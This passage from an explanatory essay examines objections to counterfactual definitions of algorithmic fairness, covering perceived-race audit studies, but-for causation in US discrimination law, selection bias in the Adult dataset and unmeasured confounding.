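The reply is less helpful for path-specific fairness, which requires varying the items separately. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar proposal by the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks". She objects that the metaphor suggests each stick would keep its effects if the others changed. If a name affects employers only because of what they associate with it, its effect would change along with those associations.

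Another response is to use backtracking counterfactuals. Structural causal models normally change a variable and leave everything before it unchanged, whereas a backtracking counterfactual also changes the past. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated as US president in January 2017, earlier events such as voter turnout would probably have been different too. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals to define discrimination without assuming modularity. This suits Bob's case, where it is natural to ask what would have been different in his family's past. But it replaces the counterfactual in the three definitions, so it does not defend them as currently written.

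### Changing only what a decision-maker perceives

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the person whose race is in question. The cause is the race that an employer or police officer perceives, and it takes effect at the moment of perception. Everything that happened earlier, including the person's schooling, stays fixed. Their proposal satisfies Holland's rule because an experimenter can change what an employer perceives.

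Audit studies follow this design. In some, researchers sent employers identical CVs under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. In a Milwaukee study, the sociologist Devah Pager matched student testers on age, appearance and manner, gave them equivalent fictitious CVs, and sent them to apply for jobs.

Kohler-Hausmann values such studies but denies that they isolate the effect of race alone. Suppose both CVs list a high school diploma. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma comes from a worse school. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from the same well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then make assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Designing the study therefore involves a judgement about which applicants deserve equal treatment. This is a strong point about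 how to interpret the result, but the experiment still shows that changing the name changed employers' decisions.

For path-specific fairness, the perceived-attribute approach answers the objection that race or sex cannot be changed, provided that only the direct path is barred. It also answers the objection for counterfactual invariance if Z is the signal itself, such as the name in a name-swap audit of a language model. It does not answer the objection for counterfactual fairness, which also covers the influence of race through schooling and neighbourhood. Greiner and Rubin acknowledged that their approach depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

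This approach can also be too easy for an algorithm to satisfy. A model that receives no name, photograph or record of race passes automatically, because its inputs contain no signal from which race would be perceived. The insurer that leaves race out and charges more for red cars would also pass. For such models, the approach is little more than fairness through unawareness.

### But-for causation in court

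Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most causal inference researchers define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment, the legal category for treating people differently because of race. If the two are equivalent, studies that estimate the effect of perceived race could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

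US courts often apply a but-for test, under which a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened if their race or sex had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court used this test to decide that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made the difference. But the result depends on what stays fixed. If the employee is still gay after the change of sex, the comparison is with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired, so sex seems to make no difference. Bob's case has the same ambiguity, and the Court had to choose a comparison to apply the test.

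Anthis and Veitch also cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) as support for a counterfactual standard. The Court held that racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences were not enough to prove discrimination. But part of the ruling was about purpose, because the Court wanted evidence that the state legislature had acted "because of" an expected racial effect. A legislature's purpose is a separate question from what would have happened to one defendant if he had been of another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also note that the main US statute on employment discrimination does not always require a but-for cause, since it can be enough that race or sex was one motivating factor among others.

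The counterfactual standard can be very hard to meet. Kohler-Hausmann describes 18 robbery stings in New York in which none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a comparable white person whom agents had passed over. Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in the case.

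### People who would be missing from the data

Even with an agreed meaning for the counterfactual, a fitted model may get it wrong. The assumption of independent noise, which Fawkes and colleagues question, implies a condition called ignorability:

X(a) ⊥ A, for every value a.

Ignorability means that the features people would have with A = a do not depend on which group they are actually in. Fawkes and colleagues focus on sex at birth because it is close to random in a whole population, so ignorability is a reasonable approximation there. They then show how ignorability can fail when only some people are selected into a dataset.

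The Adult income dataset, for example, includes only people who worked and earned more than a small minimum, and women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. If sex is as good as random in the population, more than half of the men in the data would not have been in it had they been women. Every woman in the data has a job, so these men's true counterfactuals cannot look like the women in the data. But a model with independent noise implies that they do.

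Fawkes and colleagues use this to test whether ignorability holds in the Adult data. If it did, women with any particular set of features could have at most a 0.475 chance of being selected. But the dataset includes every woman in the underlying census data who meets its selection rules, so her chance is 1. Nabi and Shpitser used this dataset in their path-specific experiments, as did Chiappa and Gillam. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that it does not meet the conditions that would guarantee the path effects in those experiments can be identified.

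Passing the test would not show that ignorability holds. To support ignorability, a modeller would need to argue that the data cover the whole population, that selection does not depend on the attribute or the features, or that the effects of selection happen to cancel out. None of these is easy to defend for law-school applicants, because grades and test scores affect who applies.

One could try to interpret the model's counterfactuals differently. They might describe a male applicant who would still have applied if he had been born female, but nobody can identify such applicants. Or they might describe someone whose sex changed at the moment of application. Earlier grades and test scores should then stay the same, and the modeller should change only the recorded sex, which is close to the perceived-attribute approach.

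Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because it is not close to random even in the whole population. A child's race is associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the model only moves the problem back a generation, as in Bob's case. Silva agrees that selection is an extremely important problem but regards it as a general difficulty of causal modelling, which counterfactual fairness inherits.

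Hidden common causes of the other features can also make a supposedly fair predictor unfair. Suppose race, A, affects college grades, G = A + ε_G, and grades affect a test score, L = G + ε_L. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both noise terms have variance 1, but private tutoring affects both and gives them a correlation of 0.5. A modeller who assumes independent noise and regresses L on G gets a slope of 1.4 instead of 1. The modeller then treats the residual, L − 1.4G, as unaffected by race, but it falls by 0.4 when A changes from 0 to 1.

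*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* presents a method for finding how unfair a predictor could be if the noise in its causal model is correlated. The researchers train a fair predictor under the assumption of independent noise, then treat a version of the model with correlated noise as the truth. They search, within a chosen limit on the correlations, for the values that make the predictor most unfair. Even with strong confounding, the fairness of these predictors suffered less than that of models that used all the features or left out only the protected attribute. This is somewhat reassuring for counterfactual fairness, but the law-school example correlates the noise in grades with the noise in test scores, so it does not cover the problem that Fawkes and colleagues describe, where the noise depends on the protected attribute itself.

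### Why film reviews are an easier case

With counterfactual invariance, Z can be a variable that raises fewer of these problems than race or sex. If Z is a film's genre, the reviewer exists before watching the film, so the same person could have watched a horror film instead of a comedy, and the change happens at a definite time. An experimenter could assign films to reviewers at random, which would make ignorability true by design. The experimenter would still have to specify which horror film replaces the comedy, but could do so by choosing one.

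A film's genre is partly made up of features such as jokes or monsters, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument would suggest. But those features belong to the film, not the review, so an arrow from genre to review still connects two separate things.

Sentiment is less straightforward because it could mean the reviewer's opinion before writing or the tone of the finished review. The counterfactual is fairly clear for opinion, and a shop could test it by sending some customers defective shoes. Tone is made up of the review's words, so it is not a separate cause of them. Veitch and colleagues' claim that sentiment affects a review's length therefore makes most sense if sentiment means the reviewer's opinion.

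However, if Z is the author's race or sex, the counterfactual review is as ambiguous as Bob's counterfactual life, because it depends on what the author would have experienced before writing it.
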